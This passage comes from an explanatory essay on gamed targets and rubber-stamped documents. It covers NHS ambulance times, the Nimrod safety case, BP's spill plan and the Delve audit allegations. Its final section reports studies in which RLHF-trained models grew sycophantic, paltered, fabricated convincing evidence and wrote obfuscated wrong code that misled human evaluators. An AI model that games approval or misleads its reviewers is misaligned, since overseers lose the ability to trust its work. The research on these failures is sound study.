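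In the best-known British example, the National Health Service in England had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. From 2002 this target counted towards the public rating of zero to three stars given to each ambulance trust, the local body that runs the service. Managers of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs.

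*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) plots response times from two kinds of ambulance trust. In one, the number of calls declined unevenly as response times got longer, with no jump at the 8-minute target. In the other, the number spiked at 8 minutes and dropped sharply just after. Staff had probably changed times between 8 and 9 minutes to bring them under the target. The health inspectorate found such "corrections" in about a third of trusts.

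Richard Hamblin, who worked on the inspectorate's analysis, and Gwyn Bevan describe the test in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009). The inspectors fitted a trend to the number of calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it through the following minute, and compared the prediction with the number of calls recorded in that minute. In most of the trusts with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval.

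One trust's recorded times had spikes at every whole minute because staff had entered many of them by hand, rounded to the nearest minute. The spike at 8 minutes was therefore a sign of poor records, not gaming. Anyone looking for bunching should check whether it also appears at thresholds that carry no reward.

Bunching can also come from real changes in behaviour. English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours, and the number leaving the department peaked at four hours, though less sharply than the ambulance times. A doctor who hurries to admit a patient after three hours and fifty-five minutes meets the target without falsifying anything. The distribution of times doesn't show whether hurrying helped the patient.

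The results of whole organisations can also cluster near a target. In the year to March 2000, some ambulance trusts reached only about 40% of category A calls in time. By 2009–10, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011), every service was between 70.8% and 78.3%, and the national figure was 74.3%. The range narrowed perhaps partly because services gained little by going far beyond the 75% target. But mergers had also replaced many small trusts with fewer, larger ones, and averaging over larger areas narrows the range even if nobody aims at the target.

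### How much of the ambulance improvement was real

Bevan and Hamblin report that the ambulance improvements were mostly real, despite the spikes. The worst "corrections" would have raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. The number of trusts meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 in 2004–05, out of about 31. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without star ratings, and their services still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. This suggests that public ratings changed how English trusts worked as well as what they reported, although other differences may explain part of the gap. Scotland set a later deadline, and Welsh auditors found serious management failures in Wales.

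It is harder to say how much faster ambulances became, because rewriting the times was only one way to improve the figures. Trusts started the clock at different moments. They also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and put from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in category A. If staff downgrade a call after the ambulance arrives late, the late response disappears from the category A figures without leaving a spike. Staff at many trusts alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. A government audit in 2006 found inaccurate recording at six of the 31 trusts, including some that had changed a call's urgency after the job was done.

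Exposure did not always stop ambulance services from altering response times. After inspectors had identified Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders, its control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

The theory predicts that effort will also move away from whatever the target leaves out. The star ratings had no target for reaching less urgent calls within 8 minutes. In each of the five years from 2000–01, only one trust reached 75% of these calls that fast, and the worst trust's figure fell from 35% to 27%. Performance on these calls mostly stagnated, which looks more like neglect than a large transfer of effort. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a similar problem later, when patients who were not in immediate need, and whom no target covered, sometimes waited several hours. A national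 review eventually changed the target for the most urgent calls to seven minutes and based it on when the right vehicle arrived.

Bevan and Hood describe a much clearer case of harm, in a hospital eye department. The department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The waiting times for new patients could have been accurate, so neither checking them for bunching nor auditing them would have uncovered the problem, which came to light through clinical incident forms covering all the patients.

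Outside measurements sometimes differed from the reported figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey of patients, only 77% said they had. Some patients will have misjudged the time, so the survey can't establish the true figure, but the gap is large enough to make the official one doubtful. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks on such data an "audit hole". They suggest that ministers may have preferred not to check because they too benefited from the reported success.

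### Whether a completed surgical checklist makes surgery safer

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later counts the sponges and instruments. A completed form records that the team made these checks. Hospitals separately record deaths and complications, which show whether patients did better.

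Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) ran the first large study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States, and compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Teams carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked in 57% of operations, up from 34%, but still missed at least one step in the other 43%.

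Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

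In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for its result was that many teams had not really used the checklist. The reported compliance figures can't rule this out, because the hospitals supplied them. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital whose records showed 100% completion of the checklist's pre-incision section. Teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 items, and no team carried out all of them. The study covered one hospital in another country, so it shows only that near-perfect records can accompany very poor use. Leape's explanation remains plausible but unproven for Ontario.

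Other critics said that the Ontario study was too small to detect a realistic benefit, since so few patients die in any three months. The estimated odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This is good evidence that mandated adoption did not produce anything like the near-halving at the eight hospitals. It is only weak evidence against a smaller but worthwhile benefit, because the interval allows for a fall of up to a fifth. With about 109,000 operations and a death rate of 0.71%, a fall that large would save around 155 lives every three months.

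Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group, so other changes could have inflated or hidden the checklist's benefit. Staff at the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were watching them. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial suggests that the checklist can help patients, although two hospitals that volunteered may have introduced it more carefully than hospitals under a mandate would.

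In a study of about 25,000 operations at a Dutch university hospital, Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) found that patients whose teams completed the whole surgical checklist had 0.44 times the odds of death of patients treated before it was introduced. Partial completion brought no clear benefit. But teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but this may not fully account for the effect of emergencies. If a hospital then rewarded complete checklists, staff could fill them in during emergencies too, and the association with survival would weaken even if nobody's care got worse.

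The Dutch figures show that a completed checklist is poor evidence of safety, even if using one properly makes patients safer. An observer in the operating theatre can measure how far the record differs from what the team did, as the back-checks did for Gujarat's audits. Gujarat's regulator could also reward accuracy, because it could compare each auditor's figures with someone else's. Under that system, auditors reported more violations and the dirtiest plants polluted less.

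## Inquiries and case reports on documents that passed review

Regulators and hospitals rarely repeat measurements as the Gujarat researchers did, so a bad document can stay on file for years. Often nobody reads it closely until a disaster leads to an inquiry into who approved it. An unusually detailed inquiry followed the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. Much of the criticism in his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerned the aircraft's safety case.

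The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to a bay in the lower fuselage where fuel could reach a very hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979, and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and ran into the bay, which the crew could not reach and which had no fire suppression system.

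The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which covered identifying and assessing the hazards. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

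BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, listed as Hazard H73, was marked as both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team also signed it off without reading the reports carefully. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

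The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the Review says should have been a wake-up call. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

### Whether this was gaming or neglect

As in the furniture workshop, but on a larger scale, a dangerous machine had approved paperwork. The workshop's safety officer worked to raise the score, whereas the Review mostly describes people who put little effort into the document at all. They assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise.

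People trusted the aircraft before it had a safety case and so saw little need to check one, which means this is not surrogation. Once approved, the safety case could strengthen the assumption that the aircraft was safe, which had made everyone careless about the document.

Most of what the Review describes is therefore neglect. The officer's second draft gave head office no sign that anything was wrong, but the gaps in BAE's reports were apparently obvious, often with just a vague recommendation for "further work". A reviewer who had read the reports and checked only whether every hazard had been closed could have sent them back.

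BAE's conduct at the handover meetings was closer to gaming. The company kept quiet about the open hazards, which made approval more likely without making the aircraft safer. If it did so deliberately, as Haddon-Cave found, this could also be called deception. The omission worked because the people giving approval relied on a presentation instead of the reports.

People did work towards a measured target, but it was to save money. The part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the Review, records that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former senior RAF officer as saying that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budget. This is roughly what Holmstrom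 and Milgrom's model would predict, and the work people neglected included reading safety cases.

### Haddon-Cave's wider criticisms

The Review also lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave saw such problems in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases.

Some of the twelve are forms of gaming. Writers often padded safety cases to justify an invoice or to give them a "thud factor" when they landed on a desk. They also tended to supply the answer the customer or designer wanted. The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a longer document could make the worst dangers harder to find. This is a real example of the extremal problem Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

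Other shortcomings came from giving the work to people who did not know the aircraft. Outside consultants, some of whom might never have visited the type of aircraft they were writing about, assembled design papers from decades earlier. Haddon-Cave called this archaeology, and complained that it described the aircraft as designed and ignored how they had aged. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write their safety case, and very few there knew it existed. Auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the right process rather than whether the argument was sound.

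These problems were known before 2009. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that railway companies wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

Haddon-Cave's most basic criticism is that a safety case sets out to show that something is safe, which encourages its writers to collect supporting evidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls the Nimrod safety case a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename these documents "Risk Cases", write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and keep them short. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly.

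Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. One outcome was an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, counts it among the Review's most significant results. But the proposals for better safety cases were based on an experienced inquirer's judgement rather than a trial, so it is hard to know how much difference a shorter document or a new name would make.

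### Disputes about the Review

BAE apologised the day after the Review came out. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, but did not address the finding that it had deliberately withheld information. At a later meeting, its chairman played down the Review because it had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). The campaign opposes BAE's business, so its account is not neutral.

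Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE also said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". This claim has some basis, because enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, most of the wreckage disappeared, and the coroner and Haddon-Cave disagreed about where the fuel had come from. But the Review concluded that the hot duct undoubtedly ignited the fuel, and the safety case should have dealt with that danger wherever the fuel came from.

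A more serious challenge concerns who was to blame. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique, argues that Haddon-Cave had evidence tracing the failures to a 1987 RAF policy but dated them from 1998 without explanation, and so blamed officers for a problem they had inherited. A related page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says the people he named had no right of reply.

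If these critics are right about the dates, the savings targets that followed the 1998 defence review explain less of the decline in safety than Haddon-Cave suggested. Even these critics describe the safety case as poorly managed. Owen reported in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that senior officers escaped prosecution. No criminal trial therefore tested the Review's account of what they did. The Review had no statutory powers, and it worked from ministry premises with some ministry staff. Pennington nevertheless thought that its conclusions and its naming of people left no doubt about its independence.

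### Fantasy documents and BP's oil-spill plan

Engineers could have dealt with the Nimrod's fire risk if someone had told them to. In other cases, an organisation has to produce a plan for an event that nobody knows how to manage. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans *fantasy documents* in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His examples include plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, protecting American civilians in a nuclear war, and cleaning up enormous oil spills.

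Clarke explains why sensible people write fantasy documents. A company wants permission to do something dangerous, and a regulator asks what it will do if the worst happens. Answering "Nobody knows" might end the project, so the planners look for a familiar event that seems similar. American officials, for example, planned for evacuations in a nuclear war by comparing them to evacuations before hurricanes. Because people have experience of hurricanes, the comparison makes an unknown look like a risk that is under control. The planners may believe the comparison themselves, so a fantasy document need not be deceitful.

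This differs from ordinary gaming, such as the workshop example, where the safety officer could have spent the time getting the fan repaired. Someone writing a fantasy document has no such repair to make, because the plan can only reassure. Better reviewing can't produce a better plan, but it can make the regulator admit that no workable plan exists and decide whether the activity should go ahead anyway.

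It is hard to tell a fantasy from a sound plan that nobody has needed yet, because no plan for a rare disaster has a track record. A reviewer can at least ask whether anyone has carried out the main steps at anything like the proposed scale, and look for drills that went wrong.

BP's 582-page regional oil-spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico claimed that the company and its contractors could remove about 20 million gallons of oil a day, or nearly 480,000 barrels, the Associated Press reported in June 2010. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had killed 11 workers and started a spill from BP's well that lasted nearly three months. Federal scientists later estimated that the well had released 4.9 million barrels, of which crews skimmed about 3% and burned about 5%. Skimming and burning therefore removed roughly 390,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than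 the plan claimed could be removed in one day.

The regulators' measure helps explain the gap, because it was a reasonable way to total equipment but a poor guide to how much oil would be recovered. Under federal rules, a skimmer's daily capacity was the manufacturer's rated throughput, reduced by a fixed percentage. A company could therefore raise its figure by listing more skimmers, even if they would spend most of a real spill searching for oil or waiting for calmer seas.

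According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, BP's plan considered three worst-case spills, ranging from 28,033 to 250,000 barrels. It used identical language to assess the shoreline damage from each, although the largest spill was almost nine times the size of the smallest. This is a crude version of the comparison with a familiar event that Clarke described, since it treats a large spill as a small one that only needs a bigger response.

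The plan also listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the Gulf's wildlife, though none of them live there. The writers had copied part of the wildlife section from government web pages without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. They also named as an expert adviser a turtle specialist who had died in 2005. These mistakes are better evidence of neglect than of gaming, since they would not have helped the plan win approval. They also suggest that nobody with local knowledge at the federal agency that approved the plan read it closely.

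The commission noted that plans from ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were almost identical to BP's, and that three of them also mentioned walruses. Anyone who compared the five plans could have seen that the companies had not thought separately about their own wells.

### A Karachi factory certified weeks before a fire

Inspectors can also miss a danger during a visit. On 11 September 2012, more than 250 people died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, where locked exits and barred windows trapped workers inside. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers health and safety as well as child labour and pay. RINA had relied on inspections by a local subcontractor. *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*, by Declan Walsh and Steven Greenhouse,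 describes the case in the *New York Times* of December 2012.

In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, after prosecutors linked it to an extortion demand. Factory inspectors could not have been expected to predict arson, but they check exits so that people can escape a fire whatever its cause.

RINA has denied responsibility, and the certificate alone doesn't show what went wrong. Inspectors may have missed the problem through error or neglect, or managers may have gamed the inspection by opening the doors for the visit and locking them afterwards. Factories normally pay for their own SA8000 audits, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system, which gives certifiers a reason not to look too closely. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to know whether the doors were locked during the inspection and on an ordinary working day.

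### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous accuser made similar claims about security certificates against Delve, an American technology start-up that sold software for passing security and privacy audits. Its investors had valued it at about $300 million. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. Businesses often ask for one before sharing data with a supplier.

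DeepDelver's Substack post *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company Delve produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and told customers they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), an Italian news article, describes the accusations in more detail, including allegedly fabricated minutes of board meetings that never took place and results of tests that nobody ran. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve generated final reports before any independent review could happen.

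The best-known figure comes from hundreds of confidential draft reports found through a leaked spreadsheet. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) recounts DeepDelver's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. They shared the same text, including its grammatical mistakes, and differed only in the customer's name, logo and signature.

Delve denies the allegations. It says it provides an automation platform, and independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. It also says it gives customers templates for documenting their procedures, not "pre-filled evidence". Its chief executive told customers that the claims were "falsified" and came from an "AI-generated email", according to Blasting News' *Delve accusata di frode* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarity of the reports to standard industry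 templates.

Templates are a reasonable explanation for some of the similarity. Audit opinions use standard wording, and two small software companies with the same cloud provider may have very similar controls. Similarity is more suspicious in the parts that should describe what an auditor found at a particular company. The timing matters more, because if Delve wrote conclusions before anyone had gathered the evidence, the reports could not have been based on it, even if every sentence happened to be true. Inventing a board meeting would go beyond gaming and count as fraud.

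Delve advertised itself as an AI company, but there is little sign that AI wrote the reports. DeepDelver accused it of using very little AI and of leaving customers to choose between accepting fake evidence and doing most of the work by hand. The repeated mistakes also suggest copying, because a language model that wrote 494 reports separately would probably vary its wording and would be unlikely to make the same slip in every one. Someone could still have used a model to write the original template. But the alleged problem would be possible without AI, unlike the consultancy reports in which AI has invented references.

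By the end of March 2026, Delve had disabled the demo-booking button on its website, and its lead investor, Insight Partners, had removed an article praising the company. Inc. reported that several customers, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, had announced they were moving to competitors. Two weaker sources describe what happened next. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from a company that also sells compliance services, reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that a class action followed. Neither event would establish that the allegations are true.

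A customer reading one of these reports might have noticed nothing odd, because the copying shows only when someone compares many reports, as with the oil companies' plans. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary by lawyers, suggests another warning sign that also depends on comparing many reports. A single company with no security incidents may simply be well run, but it is suspicious if dozens or hundreds of audited companies all report none.

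### Why failures make a poor sample

Haddon-Cave spent two years examining the Nimrod's safety case because the aircraft had caught fire. Nobody sets up an inquiry like that for an aircraft that lands safely, so it is hard to know how often equally bad documents do no harm.

Suppose a ministry has 100 aircraft types and half of them have poor safety cases. Two types have fatal accidents, and inquiries find that both had poor safety cases. This would happen by chance about one time in four even if the quality of a safety case made no difference to safety. The other 48 types with poor safety cases would have had no accident to investigate.

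A lack of accidents is also weak evidence of safety. The Nimrod flew for decades with its dangerous duct, and people took this record as evidence that it was "safe anyway". To find out whether good safety cases prevent accidents, researchers would need to choose a sample of safety cases without regard to what happened later, and compare the documents with the condition of the equipment.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson makes a related complaint about the debate over safety cases. He found a critical paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson unbalanced, partly because it gave so much attention to the well-known failure of the Nimrod. He preferred to look at published data from regions such as the North Sea, where oil companies must write safety cases. *Safety Cases*, an academic paper on the evidence for the method, still leaves open which research methods to use to measure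 its benefits.

The same problem affects the Delve case. Lawyers writing for Mondaq suspect the alleged practices are unusual, but concede that there is no way to tell how widespread they are. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns of a growing risk from automation that moves faster than independent checking. That is plausible, but one disputed case can't show whether the risk is growing.

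Motives are even harder to establish. Haddon-Cave questioned people years after the handover meetings, when they knew that 14 people had died and that they might be blamed. An engineer who said nothing about the open hazards might have been hiding them, or might have thought them unimportant because he too believed the aircraft was safe. Others in the room could not have told which. Dates are easier to check. If Delve's reports contained auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, the files' editing histories could show it, whatever anyone at the company intended.

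## Experiments in which people judge model outputs

An experiment, unlike an inquiry, can show how often reviewers approve bad work. Researchers give people a batch of outputs, some of them known to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones people approve. They can also compare a model's outputs from before and after it was trained on approval, to see whether the training changed what reviewers let through. Most of these outputs are short answers or small programs, because documents such as safety cases have no answer key.

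### What human ratings reward

Developers who train a model on human ratings hope that a high rating means a good answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having crowdworkers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group rated each text overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and going off topic.

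The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the source material. This is probably partly because checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors.

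People's general impression of a text still influenced them when they checked it for specific errors. Crowdworkers sometimes saw a text that a model had written for a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the request. A reviewer who fills in a rubric item by item could make the same mistake.

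Hosking and colleagues also gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. For each kind of error, the researchers carefully checked 300 texts themselves and used their verdicts as an estimate of the truth. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the text was assertive. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. A careful writer could therefore get a lower accuracy rating for admitting uncertainty.

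Across all the texts, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality marks was 0.68. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the high marks. Llama 2 13B, which had been trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. This hints that such training makes models more assertive, but the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

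Raters can also reward *sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The best-known early paper on this is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), Sharma and colleagues found increased sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful. They also tested whether a model could mislead people, but they explicitly told it to deceive them, so that test doesn't show whether a model learns to mislead people from ratings.

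Those studies used models that are now several generations old. More recently, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a person questioned a model's answer, the model tended to treat the question itself as evidence that it had been wrong. The paper suggests that the model learned this from RLHF, because people usually ask for another look when an answer is poor, but the experiments could not test this conjecture by looking inside the model. This tendency matters for document review because reviewers often ask authors whether they are sure. If a model backs down whether or not it was right, the reviewer learns nothing from its change of answer.

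The ratings may also be unreliable because, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, people often answer rating questions without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In Baker's terms, this is distortion as well as noise, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not average out the distortion. It is harder to say which verdicts were right, since questions of harm have no agreed answers.

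*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how training on ratings affects a model. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received a perfect rating of 5, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. The safety officer's second draft was an example of paltering. These results don't measure how many wrong answers a human reviewer would approve.

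### Training two small models on approval

Wen and colleagues trained language models against stand-ins for human approval and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. They published a preprint in 2024 and presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The experiment measures the target, the reviewer score and the training proxy separately, so it can show which of them improved.

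One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and two possible answers. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. Earlier evaluators, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

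Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Wen and colleagues began by training them to imitate good examples: Llama-2-7B learned from existing answers and arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B from correct programs. They then used reinforcement learning, with three different proxies in separate runs:

- The *task-specific* proxy for reading was a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
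- The *general* proxy for reading was a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- The programming proxy gave a reward for passing the two easiest official tests.

The programming proxy was based on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The two-test proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

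For the reading task, the judges were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage but had only 3 minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. For the programming task, the judges were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced Python programmers. They had 10 minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

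Wen and colleagues recruited 45 evaluators for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model during a trial round. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. Each comparison used 250 questions.

### Higher approval without better answers

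Approval rose in all three runs, but correctness barely changed.

| Training proxy | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

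With the task-specific proxy, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The false-approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the wrong answers can't explain the increase. This also makes the sample smaller than 250, probably about 100 questions per comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

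These figures also show how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. An evaluator errs either by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in wrong approvals, as a share of all outputs, is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in the error rate. For programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals were for wrong programs. For the general reading proxy, wrong approvals account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific proxy, wrong approvals rose by about 10.8 points while approvals of right answers fell by about 4.8, so the training made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

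Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators put less effort into checking the trained models' outputs. In the reading task, people used the full 3 minutes for both versions of the model. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific proxy, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of 0.049 from ten people.

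Shallow checks of the outputs became less useful after reinforcement learning. Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option and then arguing for the other, and its invented evidence could be irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its faulty reasoning was harder to spot, and it invented or selected evidence that people found convincing.

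After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which let a reader check a program piece by piece. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The evaluator caught the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem because it failed the first test they wrote, although it passed 58.3% of the official tests.

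To test whether reinforcement learning makes models more convincing whatever the reward, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness instead of the proxy. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the reading model wasn't rewarded for better explanations and left evaluators unsure. This is good evidence that the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

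They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained on approval. A detector's success on deliberately introduced faults may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will catch unintended ones.

### The problems in the code

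Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented a reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, at ICLR 2026. They had wanted to build on the experiment and reproduced its training result, in which the reading model's proxy reward went up while its accuracy went slightly down. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released also chose B for 88.5% of questions. These patterns led them to check the code, where they found several problems.

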